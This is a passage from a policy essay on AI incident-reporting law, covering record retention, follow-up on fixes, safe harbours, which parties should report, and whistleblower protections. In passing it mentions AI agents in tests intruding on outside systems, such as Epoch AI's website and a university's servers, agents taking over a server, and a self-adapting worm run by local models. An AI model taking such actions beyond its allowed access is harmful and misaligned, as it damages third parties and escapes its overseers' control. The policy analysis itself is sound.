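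The objections are storage costs and privacy. Transcripts of internal tests contain little personal information, but records of customers' conversations may contain a lot, and keeping them for a year makes them a target for thieves. A law could require long retention of records from tests and internal use, but of customers' data only after a suspected incident.

**Following up on fixes.** GovAI proposes requiring developers to plan how they will correct a failure, having officials check that they made the correction, and sharing the lessons with other companies. In July, OpenAI restarted its tests with tighter controls, and agents got back online a day later. This is a strong argument for following up, but the follow-up needs to test whether the new controls work, because checking only that OpenAI had installed them would have found nothing wrong.

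Ortega goes further and would let a government agency order all relevant developers to change their security after an incident at one of them, as America's nuclear regulator can do with power plants. But reactor designs change slowly, while an AI developer may rebuild its test systems every few months. An order could be out of date before everyone had complied, and officials could require a measure that suits one company's systems but weakens another's. For low-harm incidents, warning other developers and asking what they have done about the problem seems proportionate.

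### Safe harbours

GovAI also proposes a trial of safe harbours to protect companies that report early and candidly. Companies need this protection because, as Hoefer observes, a candid report may reveal what engineers knew and when they knew it. Those facts would be as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to a safety researcher.

In October, the White House's Super Intelligence Force warned developers that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). In mid-November, the White House advised federal agencies to limit regulatory liability for 12 months for companies that voluntarily report critical incidents, according to *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a post by the software company Emergent. Officials thought the older enforcement standards might discourage companies from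 sharing information.

Federal agencies can limit only their own actions. Their advice wouldn't stop a lawsuit by a victim or by California's Attorney General, who is already suing OpenAI, and such lawsuits may worry a company more than federal action. Promising protection also fits poorly with the administration's wider policy. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) describes how the administration has embraced legal liability as a way to enforce AI safety. If companies are supposed to take care because they might have to pay, each promise of protection weakens that incentive.

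How much a safe harbour weakens that incentive depends on what it covers. Kolt and colleagues propose protection from liability that arises from taking part in the reporting system, with penalties for negligent or deliberate misreporting. Under such a rule, a court could not treat the report as an admission, and the state would not fine a company for an honest mistake in its first notice. The university in the example could still sue over the intrusion and obtain the server logs. The company would lose its protection if it hid an incident, lied about it or failed to fix a fault it had already reported.

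A trial period would help settle the argument. If developers don't report more often or more candidly, the legislature can let the protection expire.

### Which organisations should have to report

State laws require only frontier developers to report incidents, and California's law merely encourages them to report those involving their smaller models. Matias and Zhang, of the Citizens and Technology Lab at Cornell University, argue that this leaves out much of the danger. In June 2026, University of Toronto researchers showed that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. No frontier developer's monitoring would detect such a worm.

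The two researchers propose judging a system's risk by how autonomous it is, where people use it and which tools it can operate, as well as the computing power used to train it. They would collect reports from the whole supply chain, because the maker of an open model, which anyone can download and run, can't see what happens to it afterwards. They also want a cheaper reporting process, with strong rules on conflicts of interest.

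There is a convincing case for widening the range of reporters, but not for giving them all the same duty. Anyone can check whether a company has crossed a computing threshold, but lawyers could argue at length over whether a booking assistant is "autonomous". Hundreds of thousands of agent tools are already in use. If every shop and clinic that runs one had to file notices, the office receiving them could get the large number of trivial reports that sceptics fear.

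The duty could vary with what each party can see.

| Reporter | What it can see | A proportionate duty |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Its own tests, internal use and many customers' activity | All three stages |
| Testing company or contractor | The tests it runs | First notice to the developer and the government |
| Company that hosts open models | Activity on its own machines | First notice of break-ins and similar events |
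| Maker of an open model | Its own tests before release, and reports from users | Same as a developer before release, then pass on what it hears |
| Business that uses an agent | Effects on its own systems and customers | Tell the supplier, and report serious events |
| Victim or member of the public | The damage, often without the cause | None, but an easy form and a reply |

The most obvious gap in a reporting duty that covers only developers is testing companies. Trajectory Labs ran the test that sent agents to Epoch AI's website, so such a duty might not have covered it. Both organisations published accounts voluntarily, and Epoch proposed that evaluators obtain consent before a test, monitor it while it runs and report fully afterwards. Neely thinks both were honest because each knew the other would publish. That pressure exists only when the victim knows who was responsible.

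For open models, Ortega suggests that the company hosting a model might be the one to notify the government, though he leaves the question for further research. This arrangement would not cover someone who runs a model on a laptop, so officials would have to rely on victims and security researchers to report those incidents.

### Whistleblowers and the events a company decides not to report

Under any of these schemes, the developer decides first whether an event is reportable. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that California's law has no systematic way to verify compliance. Enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. When an incident happens inside the company and hurts nobody, a whistleblower may be the only one of these with any evidence of it.

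LawAI's analysis shows how much an employee's protection depends on the reporting threshold. Suppose a developer's engineers discover that agents have taken over a server, and the company's lawyers decide that the company doesn't have to report it.

Any employee who has reasonable cause to believe that the law required a report can tell the authorities, and her employer may not retaliate even if she turns out to be wrong. If the event plainly falls below the threshold, the company has broken no law by staying silent, so this protection doesn't apply. She is then protected only if her job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents and she reasonably believes that a catastrophic risk poses a specific and substantial danger to the public. An incident that might have harmed 20 people would not meet that standard.

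A lower threshold would therefore protect more whistleblowers without any change to employment law. Once the server takeover is reportable, failing to report it is a violation, and any employee can safely disclose that violation.

Other gaps would remain. California's protections don't extend to contractors, although developers often hire them to test models for dangerous behaviour. The state can fine a company only $10,000 for retaliating, though an employee can also sue for damages. The law also doesn't explicitly protect someone who goes to the press, even in an emergency. If the people who told Reuters that OpenAI officials had known about the German wiki for weeks were employees, they may have had little legal protection.

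Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel for raising concerns, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and brief the board every quarter. The channel may resolve some disputes before anyone goes to the state, but the law doesn't forbid a company from working out who made a complaint, which could be easy in a small safety team.

Whistleblowers can be mistaken, and some will complain about incidents their employer has already reported. LawAI notes that companies can avoid these duplicate complaints by telling staff when they have filed a report. A law could also require a company to log each decision not to report, with a one-sentence explanation, and let safety staff and state inspectors read the log. Engineers could then challenge specific decisions they disagreed with, and inspectors could compare the log with the company's test records.
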